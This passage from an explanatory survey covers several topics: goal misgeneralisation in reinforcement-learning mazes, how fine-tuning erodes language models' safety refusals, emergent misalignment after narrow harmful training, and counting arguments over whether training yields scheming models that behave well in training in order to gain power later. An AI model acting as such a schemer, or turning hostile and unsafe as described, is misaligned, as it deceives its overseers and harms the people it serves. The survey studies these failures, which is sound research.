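Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between such pairs, but they mostly did. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent chooses one object over the other. For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs,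 excluding near-ties, though preferences can be this consistent without being the intended ones.

Crosses mattered most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Scimeca and colleagues found the opposite for image classifiers, which relied on colour. The cue a network picks up seems to depend on details of the network and the images, so a ranking from one experiment may not hold in another.

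Agents often kept their early goals after training on new ones. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. In general, agents valued features from their first goal much more than similar agents that had never trained on those features.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more strongly, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. Brown and Young compare this with gradient starvation. The agent could already find red crosses by looking for red, so it learned little about the shape. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change the agent's preferences considerably, but only if the goals shared a feature.

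Early training can also make it harder for an agent to learn at all. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that too much training on an agent's first experiences could permanently damage its later learning, even though the data it collected later were good enough to learn from. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, researchers have more recently attributed such problems less to early overfitting than to measurable causes, such as neurons that have stopped responding. Brown and Young's agents usually recovered quickly when the goal changed, so an old goal can persist even in an agent that learns its new task well.

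### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also built a simple model, called latent policy gradients, to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Each agent gets ten hidden numbers, w, which determine how much it values each colour and shape. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's features and S is a table describing how readily agents learn each feature and how much they confuse it with others. The probability of choosing an object is proportional to e^v, and reaching neither object has a value of zero.

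The model simulates training by adjusting w to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. Another term, of strength τ, keeps the agent from becoming completely reliable, so each stage stops when the value of the goal reaches 1/τ.

Suppose τ is 0.5, so each stage raises the goal's value to 2. Suppose also that all features are equally easy to learn, agents never confuse them, and every value starts at zero. Each stage then splits the required increase equally between the goal's colour and shape.

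| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

After training on a red diamond, the agent already gives a red cross a value of 1, so the second stage adds only 0.5 each to the values of red and of crosses. The example reproduces the persistence of early goals, the weaker learning of new features, and the order effects that appear only when goals share a feature. Surprisingly, the agent would still prefer its old goal if it saw both after the second stage, because it values a red diamond at 2.5 and a red cross at 2.

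Brown and Young fitted the model to the real agents by choosing 57 numbers, including the entries of S, and used the same numbers for all 298 agents. They compared this model with one that ignores the order of the stages and one that uses only the last stage. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred.

| Model | Counting all episodes | Leaving out episodes where the agent reached neither object |
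|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.3% | 71.7% |

An agent's earlier goals clearly matter, but their order adds little across the whole set of agents. Even when the model was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was about half that of treating every outcome as equally likely.

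This model describes training history and doesn't measure the loss landscape. The ten hidden numbers aren't parameters of the network, and the researchers inferred S from the agents' choices, not from curvature, volume or the LLC. The results show path dependence in behaviour, but not whether a barrier or a flat region keeps the old goal in place.

Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. Their model assumes that an agent values an object by adding up the values of its features, which may fail for more complicated goals. They trained each agent with only one random seed. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone could change an agent's preference, some of the model's errors may be due to chance and others to something missing from the model.

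### Training on the worst levels

Developers could try to find the levels where a wrong goal fails and train the agent on those, instead of predicting which goal it will pick up. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a way to do this without knowing the wrong goal in advance.

They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly on it and still do badly on the intended one. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the best possible return on every level is 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average return may therefore produce this agent. Their first theorem proves that such an agent can exist, but whether training finds it depends on inductive bias.

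Minimax-regret training replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary that looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on them. If an agent ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary can keep giving it levels with the cheese elsewhere, which raises its average regret from 0.01 to as much as 1.

The second theorem guarantees that this works under ideal conditions. If the agent can see which level it is in, an optimal policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels it might meet in use. The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect. It covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it requires the reward to be correct on them.

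Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and the wrong goal was to collect more keys than it needed. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, avoiding goal misgeneralisation required about 10% of levels to distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The required share therefore varies by game, and the 2% that was enough in CoinRun may not be enough elsewhere.

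The adversarial methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The best combination edited levels as well as replaying them, and used the highest possible return on each. It worked in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

An adversary could help because it automatically raises the share of episodes with a randomly placed cheese while the agent handles them badly. In the earlier regret-landscape calculation, raising that share from 1% to 60% cut the number of episodes before the intended policy prevailed from about 420,000 to about 4,600.

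In practice, developers don't know the highest possible return on each level, so the adversary has to estimate it, often by using the best return the agent has achieved on that level. Suppose the highest possible return is 1, but the agent has never earned more than 0.2. If it now earns 0.2 on average, its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is 0.8, which gives the adversary no basis for choosing the level. This was a serious problem in the key game, where agents rarely earned high returns on distinguishing levels by chance. With this estimate, the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

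*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of minimax regret. If some regret is unavoidable, the adversary may choose only levels where the agent can't improve, so learning stalls.

The methods also failed when levels that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one were so rare that the adversary hardly ever found any. If there were none at all, replaying old levels couldn't help, but editing levels could if the edits could create some. When the adversary can't choose any such level, both goals lead to the same regret, and inductive bias again determines which one the agent learns.

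## Why can further training change a model's behaviour far beyond the new data?

Brown and Young's maze agents often kept an early goal after training on a new one. The effects of safety training in language models can be much less durable. After pretraining a model, developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If someone later fine-tunes it for a narrower job, it may begin to comply with requests it used to refuse, even when the new data are unrelated to those requests.

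*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites two results from Qi and colleagues (2023). One pass of training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised a safety-trained chat model's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. Five passes through ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

The ten examples directly rewarded harmful answers, so a large change is not surprising. The effect of training on Alpaca is more puzzling. Part of the explanation is that new data change the loss landscape. If the new examples contain no harmful requests, the loss does not measure whether the model still refuses such requests, so training does not correct the model if it stops refusing.

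Suppose a model's refusals depend on 1,000 directions in a parameter space with a billion dimensions. A random step would put only about a millionth of its squared length into those directions. Ordinary fine-tuning damages refusals far more than such steps would, so its steps can't be random with respect to those directions.

### A path that bends

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning can start out harmless and still end up in the sensitive directions, because the fine-tuning loss is curved. They consider two loss landscapes over the same parameters, one for fine-tuning and one for safety. Gradient descent lowers the fine-tuning loss without using the safety loss. The safety loss is the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to reference answers, such as refusals.

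Suppose parameter a improves the model's maths and parameter s affects whether it refuses. Both start at 0. The fine-tuning loss is ½(a − 1)² + ½as + ½s², and the safety loss is 50s². The fine-tuning gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only a. But the term ½as makes the gradient in s depend on a, so later steps change s too. With a step size of 0.1, the parameters go from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0), then to (0.19, −0.005) and (0.271, −0.014). The safety loss is zero after one step, about 0.001 after two and about 0.01 after three.

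With very small steps, s is about −t²/4 early in training, where t is the number of steps times the step size. The safety loss is then about 3t⁴, so doubling t multiplies it by 16. Without the term ½as, s would not change.

To state this generally, let w* be the parameters before fine-tuning, and let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at w*. The Fisher information matrix F is the Hessian of the safety loss there, and P projects onto its d leading eigenvectors. Springer and colleagues' "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

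1. The safety loss has curvature of at least λ in each of those d directions and almost none in the others.
2. The fine-tuning gradient barely points in the sensitive directions, so that ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε for some small ε.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards them, so that ‖F^(1/2)PHg‖ ≥ γ.

For infinitely small steps, the path is

w(t) − w* = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³).

The second condition makes the first term nearly vanish in the sensitive directions, and the third keeps the second term from vanishing. The main theorem follows:

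‖F^(1/2)P(w(t) − w*)‖ ≥ ½γt² − cεt − O(t³),

where c depends on the largest curvature of the safety loss. Half the square of the left-hand side approximates the safety loss, so Springer and colleagues conclude that this loss grows at least as fast as t⁴. In the example, γ is 5 and ε is 0, which gives the same 3t⁴ as before.

The proof assumes that the losses are smooth and that the starting model's answers to the safety prompts are already ideal, though an appendix replaces the second assumption with a weaker condition on the local shape of the safety loss. The proof covers only an initial period of training, of unspecified length.

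The step from the theorem to the fourth-power law has a gap, because the printed proof subtracts an error of order t³, which can be larger than the t⁴ term when t is small. The gap matters if the valley in the safety loss is curved. If the safety loss in the example were 50(s + a²/4)², all three conditions would still hold with the same values, but the path would nearly follow the valley floor and the safety loss would grow only as t⁶. A further appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate along the path, and the result then also requires the coupling to outweigh the rotation. The mechanism is possible, but the three conditions alone don't make the damage "structurally inevitable", contrary to the paper's claim.

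The curved valley also complicates the common defence of blocking movement in the directions that matter for safety. Freezing s would fully protect the model in the original example. In the curved version, freezing s would cause damage that grows as a⁴, because changes in a would then move the model away from the valley floor. This supports Springer and colleagues' warning that a restriction computed once, at the start, can become outdated.

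### What the tests measured

Springer and colleagues tested parts of this account on two small language models. To check whether sensitivity is concentrated, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and built an approximate Fisher matrix from the compressed gradients. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. But if each answer contributed one gradient, the matrix could have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some concentration was guaranteed.

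They also fine-tuned both models on seven datasets. In half the runs they updated all the weights, and in the other half they used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources and restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few dimensions. Another language model then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
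|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca examples selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

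Each run has an overlap score, vᵀFv, where v is the compressed change in the weights. In runs that updated all the weights, the score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the openly harmful data than for the harmless data. It did not identify the selected Alpaca examples, and with LoRA it had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Maths problems made Qwen almost as harmful as bad financial advice did, despite their lower overlap. With LoRA, neither maths nor summaries made Llama more harmful, so fine-tuning does not always cause damage.

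The score uses the final change in the weights, so it can't show whether the path bent towards the sensitive directions or pointed there from the start. Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling term γ, which required too much computation, or check whether the damage grew as t⁴. Their results support the idea that some directions matter more for safety than others, but don't test the new part of the theory.

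### Basins in language models

Chen and colleagues study what happens over larger distances. They measure the share of test questions that a model answers correctly or safely, rather than the training loss. They define a basin as the region around a model where random changes to the weights leave this score almost unchanged, which is closest to the volume sense of the word.

When the researchers moved the weights of models with seven or eight billion parameters in random directions, the scores stayed flat for some distance, forming a basin, and then collapsed. Smaller models had less distinct basins. The basin was wide for general language ability and narrower for coding and some other skills. The safety basin was about as wide as the general one in the Llama and Qwen models but much narrower in Mistral's. For one Qwen model, the researchers established with 99% confidence that adding random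 noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight leaves the safety score intact in more than 90% of directions.

These basins partly reflect the choice of pass-or-fail scores. A model whose probability of refusing falls from 99% to 60% may still refuse every time if it always gives its most likely answer. The landscape was smooth when scores were based on probabilities. Chen and colleagues argue that the pass-or-fail threshold doesn't fully explain the basins, because inside the basin the model often worded its refusals differently but still refused.

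In the worst direction found, every ability collapsed almost immediately. Fine-tuning directions fell between this worst case and random directions. Along the direction from a Qwen model to its official long-context version, safety held up about as well as in random directions. It broke down sooner along the direction found by training on Alpaca. The direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples quickly destroyed safety but left maths and coding intact.

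The width of a basin is a poor guide to safety, as the distances that parameters move in training show. Chen and colleagues take the basin's size to be about 251, the total length of noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 in each of about seven billion weights. The official long-context version is 152 units from the original model. Training on Alpaca moved the parameters 3.14 units in one run, while a run on harmful examples moved them only 0.071. By distance alone, all of these models are inside the basin, and the one trained on harmful data is the closest to its centre.

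High-dimensional geometry explains how this can happen. A random vector of length 251 has a component of only about 0.003 along any particular direction, because its length is spread over seven billion directions. A model can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still be vulnerable to a tiny step in the wrong direction.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for every direction. Suppose a model with random noise of standard deviation σ in its weights has an average score of p, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance D. The average score with noise afterwards is at least

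Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If p is 0.9 and σ is 0.003, the bound guarantees a score of 61% after a move of 0.003 and only 2% after a move of 0.01. Every fine-tuning run they measured went further than that, including the one on harmful examples. The bound also applies to a model with noise added to its weights, which is not normally the model that developers deploy.

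Some experimental evidence suggests that widening a basin reduces forgetting of general text. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with random noise in its weights, which made it more robust to such noise. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its loss on the original web text rose from 2.97 to 3.37, while a normally trained model's loss rose from 2.94 to 3.49. This doesn't show that safety training would survive fine-tuning.

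In both accounts, models are robust in most directions and fragile in a few. Chen and colleagues expect ordinary fine-tuning to be no worse than random noise if the new data resemble the old, but Springer and colleagues think that even a path that starts in a safe direction may turn towards a fragile one. Neither account predicts from a dataset's content which abilities training on it will damage.

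### Narrow data, broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned a safety-trained model to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave dangerous advice and expressed hostility to humans when asked about topics unrelated to code. A model they trained to answer the same coding requests with secure code did not.

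The effect doesn't depend on one unusual model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports it in three families of models, and in a model with only half a billion parameters. After training on new harmful datasets, the models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, so the misbehaviour is not a sign of general breakdown.

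Training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on bad advice was enough to change the model's behaviour far beyond that advice. A rank-1 adapter limits the change in a weight matrix to the product of one column and one row, so a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The result fits the idea that a few directions have a large effect on safety, but it doesn't explain why those directions exist or why training on bad advice moves the model along them.

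Chen and colleagues describe this geometrically. They moved a Qwen model's weights along the fine-tuning gradients for Betley and colleagues' two datasets. The model kept its general knowledge equally well in both directions, but it stopped refusing harmful requests much sooner along the gradient for insecure code. A model could therefore leave the safety basin while staying in the basin for general ability.

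This describes the damage more than it explains it, because the basin's shape does not show why training on insecure code should push a model in that direction. Refusing harmful requests is also only one part of alignment, and answering an innocent question with hostility is a different kind of failure.

### Is there a narrower solution?

A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice without misbehaving elsewhere. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) nearly achieved this with Llama-3.1-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice. They then selected 20 features that, when artificially adjusted, could make the original model misbehave or the fine-tuned one behave better.

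Next, they repeated the fine-tuning but penalised the model whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. A moderate penalty cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 40% to 21%. A penalty 100 times as strong cut them to 2.8%, but made 12% of answers incoherent. Averaged over six kinds of training data, a penalty of intermediate strength removed 93% of emergent misalignment and reduced performance on the narrow task by about 4%.

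The training loss rose only modestly, so models with much narrower misbehaviour can fit the data nearly as well as broadly misaligned ones. Ordinary fine-tuning still produces broadly misaligned models, which suggests an inductive bias towards them.

Changing how the step size varies during training doesn't seem to overcome this bias. Researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice using various step-size schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the step size, hoping to reach different minima. No schedule produced clearly better broad alignment at similar or lower training loss. Some runs appeared about 14 points better aligned, on a 100-point scale, than others with higher loss when tested on only 24 questions about harmful topics, but the largest such difference was 1.5 points with 320 questions. Lower training loss generally went with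 worse alignment. All the runs started from the same model and used the same data, so they may have explored only a small part of the solution set.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty also became less effective with longer training. It worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment gradually returned over further passes, even when the penalty was strong. Misalignment also returned when the researchers froze the later layers, which the penalty did not affect directly, so changes in those layers that bypassed the penalty do not fully explain the result.

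As the model generated each word, they then replaced its internal activity at the penalised layer with the original model's. The misalignment disappeared, so the harmful signal was already present at that layer. They searched again and found other features there that could cause misbehaviour, and penalising both the old and new features kept misalignment lower. The model seems to have learned another way to represent what the penalty was meant to block.

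In landscape terms, the penalty raises the loss of some broadly misaligned solutions but leaves others available. Ustaomeroglu and Qu examined internal activity and did not measure the loss between solutions, so their results don't show whether a loss barrier separates the original solution from the one training found later.

### Does the damage follow similarity?

Emergent misalignment affects some kinds of question more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that they could partly predict, before fine-tuning, where it would appear. They ran the original model on the training prompts and recorded its activations, the numbers that represent a prompt inside the network. They then averaged these activations and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average, using the angle between the average and the test prompt's activations.

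Another language model scored the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100. Answers were more harmful when the prompts were closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

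That is a stronger test than describing the damage afterwards, but the figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the best correlation. For three of the four training datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which makes harmful answers easier to give. Open-endedness did not explain the pattern for insecure code.

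They also changed the format of the training data without changing the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a programming task whose answer was a function containing the same advice. Training on the code versions caused much less misalignment than training on ordinary questions and answers, with an average difference of 52.5%. The test questions were mostly ordinary conversation, so the result fits the similarity account.

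A simple model shows how training on one prompt affects others that share its features. Suppose a network scores the harmfulness of its answer as w·φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features of prompt x. Pretraining has fixed these features, which are "asks for advice", "medicine" and "code". A medical question is (1, 1, 0), a question about money is (1, 0, 0) and a programming task is (0, 0, 1). One gradient step on the medical question adds a multiple of (1, 1, 0) to w. If this raises the harmfulness score of the medical answer by 1, it raises the score of the money answer by 0.5 and leaves the programming task's score unchanged. If the medical training example is instead written as code, (0, 1, 1), the step changes the score for the programming task but not for the question about money.

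In this model, similarity between prompts is overlap between directions in parameter space. Pretraining also matters because it determines which prompts share features. The curvature account differs only when the initial overlap is zero, where it still predicts that damage will appear later. To test it, researchers would need to track safety throughout training on tasks with no initial overlap and measure the coupling term.

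### An evil persona?

Another explanation is that models learn about malicious characters from the text they see in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes them act like one. Wang and colleagues (2025) found internal "persona" features that predicted misaligned behaviour and could cause or suppress it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that amplifying features in the original model could make it misbehave, so the relevant concepts were present before fine-tuning. They also used features found with financial advice to reduce misalignment when training models on other bad advice or on insecure code.

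Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. They compared fine-tuned models with models that they had only told to be evil or shown examples of evil answers. The fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and misbehaviour, while the prompted models showed no consistent pattern. Fine-tuning therefore did not simply switch on a persona that was equally active on all prompts, but it could still have strengthened a malicious persona that is more active on some prompts than on others.

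Different datasets may also change models in different ways. In one model, training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice produced similar internal directions associated with misalignment, but training on insecure code produced a nearly unrelated one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. These results are hard to reconcile with a single shared direction, although Ustaomeroglu and Qu's 20 features transferred better in the model they studied.

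The explanation based on learned concepts has the best causal evidence, because researchers have changed behaviour by changing internal features. Similarity is the best-supported predictor of where misbehaviour will spread. Geometry helps explain how a very small change in parameters can have such a large effect, but it has so far been less useful for predicting which behaviour will change. All three explanations could be partly right, since pretraining shapes both a model's concepts and the landscape in which fine-tuning begins.

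### Has the model's goal changed?

These changes count as goal drift only if the model pursues something different after fine-tuning. A model that stops refusing harmful requests may have lost a habit without acquiring a new aim. Emergent misalignment looks more like a change of goal, because the model remains coherent and gives harmful answers to innocent questions. But most of the evidence comes from single answers, not from watching a model work towards something over many steps.

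Li and colleagues added random tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, to the end of eight test questions. The meaning stayed largely the same, but the harmfulness of the answers to the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance from the training data did not predict these changes, but a direction fitted to other prompts predicted them moderately well. The experiment suggests caution about attributing harmful answers to a stable harmful goal, because a model with such a goal should not depend so heavily on a few meaningless characters.

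## Do volume and counting arguments show that training will produce a schemer?

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) limits the term to models that do this to gain power for themselves or for other AI systems. Other researchers often call scheming "deceptive alignment". A schemer would be much harder to notice than a model with emergent misalignment, which is easy to spot because it gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

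To be a schemer, a model must understand that developers are training it, care about what happens after the current episode (the period over which training rewards its actions), and expect good behaviour now to bring it power later. The CoinRun agents were not schemers, because they ran to the right without any such plan.

A schemer can have as low a training loss as a model with the intended goal, so both can be solutions, and inductive bias determines which one training finds. Carlsmith estimates that if ordinary methods produce a model that pursues goals, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a person, it has about a 25% chance of being a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. Both figures are personal judgements, and much of the disagreement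 is about whether it makes sense to count solutions.

### The argument from counting

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern of counting arguments. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from it will probably be an X.

In Carlsmith's version, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. A non-schemer that does well in training has to value collecting those coins (the intended goal), reward for its own sake, or something that correlates very closely with the coins (a misgeneralised goal). A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since any of these would give it a reason to collect coins now if that led to power later. On this argument, more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect a schemer.

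*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares such models to people who follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell. There is roughly one way to be a Christ and several ways to be a Luther, but there are a great many ways to be a Pascal, because a Pascal can care about anything else. Hubinger's best guess is that training will produce Pascals by default.

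Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version of this argument, which holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial probability unless we have some reason to think that training avoids it. He doesn't rely on the strict version because it assumes that training is equally likely to pick any of the models. That assumption may be wrong, just as someone in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still eat at a Mexican restaurant because they prefer the food.

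### Goals, functions and parameters

The result of a counting argument depends on whether we count goals, functions or parameter settings. Suppose a network has 100 parameters, each of which is either 0 or 1. A general rule that fits the training data fixes 30 of them and leaves 70 free, so 2^70 settings implement it. A network that memorises the data uses 50 parameters to store the training answers and 40 more to determine its answers to everything else. Those 40 parameters give 2^40 memorising functions, about a trillion, each implemented by 2^10 settings. The one general rule therefore fills about a million times as much of the parameter space as all the memorising functions together.

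The small network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled was similarly lopsided in favour of simple functions.

The same calculation could favour a schemer. Suppose the candidate models differ only in their goals, and specifying the intended goal fixes 30 parameters. A schemer can have any goal, so those 30 parameters are free, but it must fix c others for its long-term outlook and the reasoning that leads from its goal to good behaviour in training. The odds on a schemer are then 2^(30 − c) to 1. Counting only goals sets c to zero, which gives odds of about a billion to one for a schemer. If c is 10, the odds are about a million to one for a schemer, and if c is 40, they are about a thousand to one against. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a real network, or whether one has separate parameters for its goal.

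### Would the same reasoning predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope argue that counting would also lead us to expect networks to memorise their training data and fail on everything else. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers. With 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit all 992 training problems, and almost none of those get even half of the other problems right. If training were equally likely to find any assignment that fits the training problems, networks would practically never generalise, but they do.

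Bad solutions also exist in regions that training can reach. Belrose and Pope cite "poisoned" networks, which are deliberately bad solutions like those of Huang and colleagues. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%, but ordinary training found a solution nearby in parameter space that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide a die roll into "lands balanced on a corner" and "doesn't", the principle gives each a 50% chance, even though a die almost never lands that way. The choice of units raised the same problem in the ten-square level.

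Hubinger and other commenters on the essay replied that the calculation counts functions when it should count parameter settings. Simple functions correspond to more parameter settings, so a count of settings correctly predicts that networks will generalise. One commenter objected that this explanation relies entirely on simplicity, not on counting. Either way, the overfitting example refutes arguments that count functions, but it doesn't settle whether schemers or non-schemers fill more of the parameter space.

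The comparison between overfitting and scheming is also weakened by the fact that a network that has memorised its training data does badly on held-out examples from the same source, while a schemer would deliberately do well on them. Ordinary networks' success on such examples is therefore strong evidence against universal overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming.

Another exchange in the comments concerns the CoinRun agents trained with the coin moved in a few levels. A vast number of strange policies would have fitted those levels, yet training found one close to the intended policy. A defender of the counting argument answered that these agents were far too simple to scheme. For a model that can reason about its own training, almost any long-term goal might lead to good training behaviour, and moving the coin would not rule out any of those goals. The CoinRun result is encouraging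 about simple agents, but it cannot test this claim about models that can reason about their training.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network will store a goal separately from its other abilities, so that one goal could be swapped for another. They see a goal as a summary of behaviour that arises from many learned habits. If they are right, the example with 30 free goal parameters is misleading. But a bundle of habits can still produce good behaviour in training and bad behaviour elsewhere, as happened with the CoinRun agents, so their view doesn't settle which behaviour training selects.

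### Volume and path

In an appendix, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, show how to separate the effect of volume from the effect of training. Let A and B be two regions of parameter space with low training loss, such as schemers and non-schemers. Then

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ(A)/μ(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)].

Let P be the probability that training ends in a region of parameter space, and μ the probability that the random starting parameters land there. Then P = μD, where D is the average, over the region, of how many times as likely training is to end at a setting as to start there. If schemers have 1,000 times the volume of non-schemers, as measured by μ, but their D is a million times smaller, training is 1,000 times as likely to produce a non-schemer as a schemer.

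The volume hypothesis holds that differences in volume mainly determine which region of low loss training finds. In the strongest version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the second term is zero when both regions have the same loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks, but they find weaker versions more plausible, such as one in which the first term only has to be larger than the second. A counting argument about parameters needs at least this weaker version, as well as evidence that schemers occupy more volume.

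Hubinger considers two extremes of path dependence. If it is low, similar training runs all converge on essentially the same solution, which is determined by general biases such as simplicity. If it is high, runs can end in different places depending on what the model learned first. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence, citing grokking and the close match that Mingard and colleagues found between training and random sampling. As evidence for high path dependence, he cites BERT models that generalised differently after training on the same data. Brown and Young's later finding that agents keep early goals also suggests that the path matters.

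Hubinger expects schemers in both cases. With high path dependence, a model first learns rough proxies for the intended goal, such as moving right, while also learning about the world and eventually about its own training. Perfecting the proxies would take a long series of corrections, each improving the model less than the one before. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal might take only one change, after which the model would have a reason to do whatever training rewards. Hubinger argues that gradient descent would therefore make that change rather than perfect the proxies.

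Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent could find that route, because it makes small changes that must each improve performance. The two-weight network shows how the search could fail. Suppose the benefit of scheming depends on the product of a and b, where a is the strength of a long-term goal and b is the strength of the reasoning that connects it to training. The gradient for each is proportional to the other, so if both start at zero, neither grows. Hubinger assumes that the model already has the reasoning, in which case strengthening the goal alone could bring an immediate benefit.

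Carlsmith adds that training will already have moved the model towards the intended goal before it can scheme. A model that values round gold objects needs only a small change to value gold coins. Redirecting a messy set of short-term habits towards a long-term goal could take a much larger change. Carlsmith finds this reassuring but isn't confident that it rules out the route to scheming.

Hubinger and Carlsmith also disagree about whether a schemer's goal would stay the same as training continues. According to Hubinger, the schemer's particular goal no longer affects its performance, so gradient descent puts almost no pressure on it to change. In the loss landscape, changing the goal means moving in a flat direction. But nothing holds parameters in place along a flat direction either, and Carlsmith suggests that the goal could drift. If so, a schemer that wanted to protect its present goal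 might gain little from behaving well.

### Simplicity against speed

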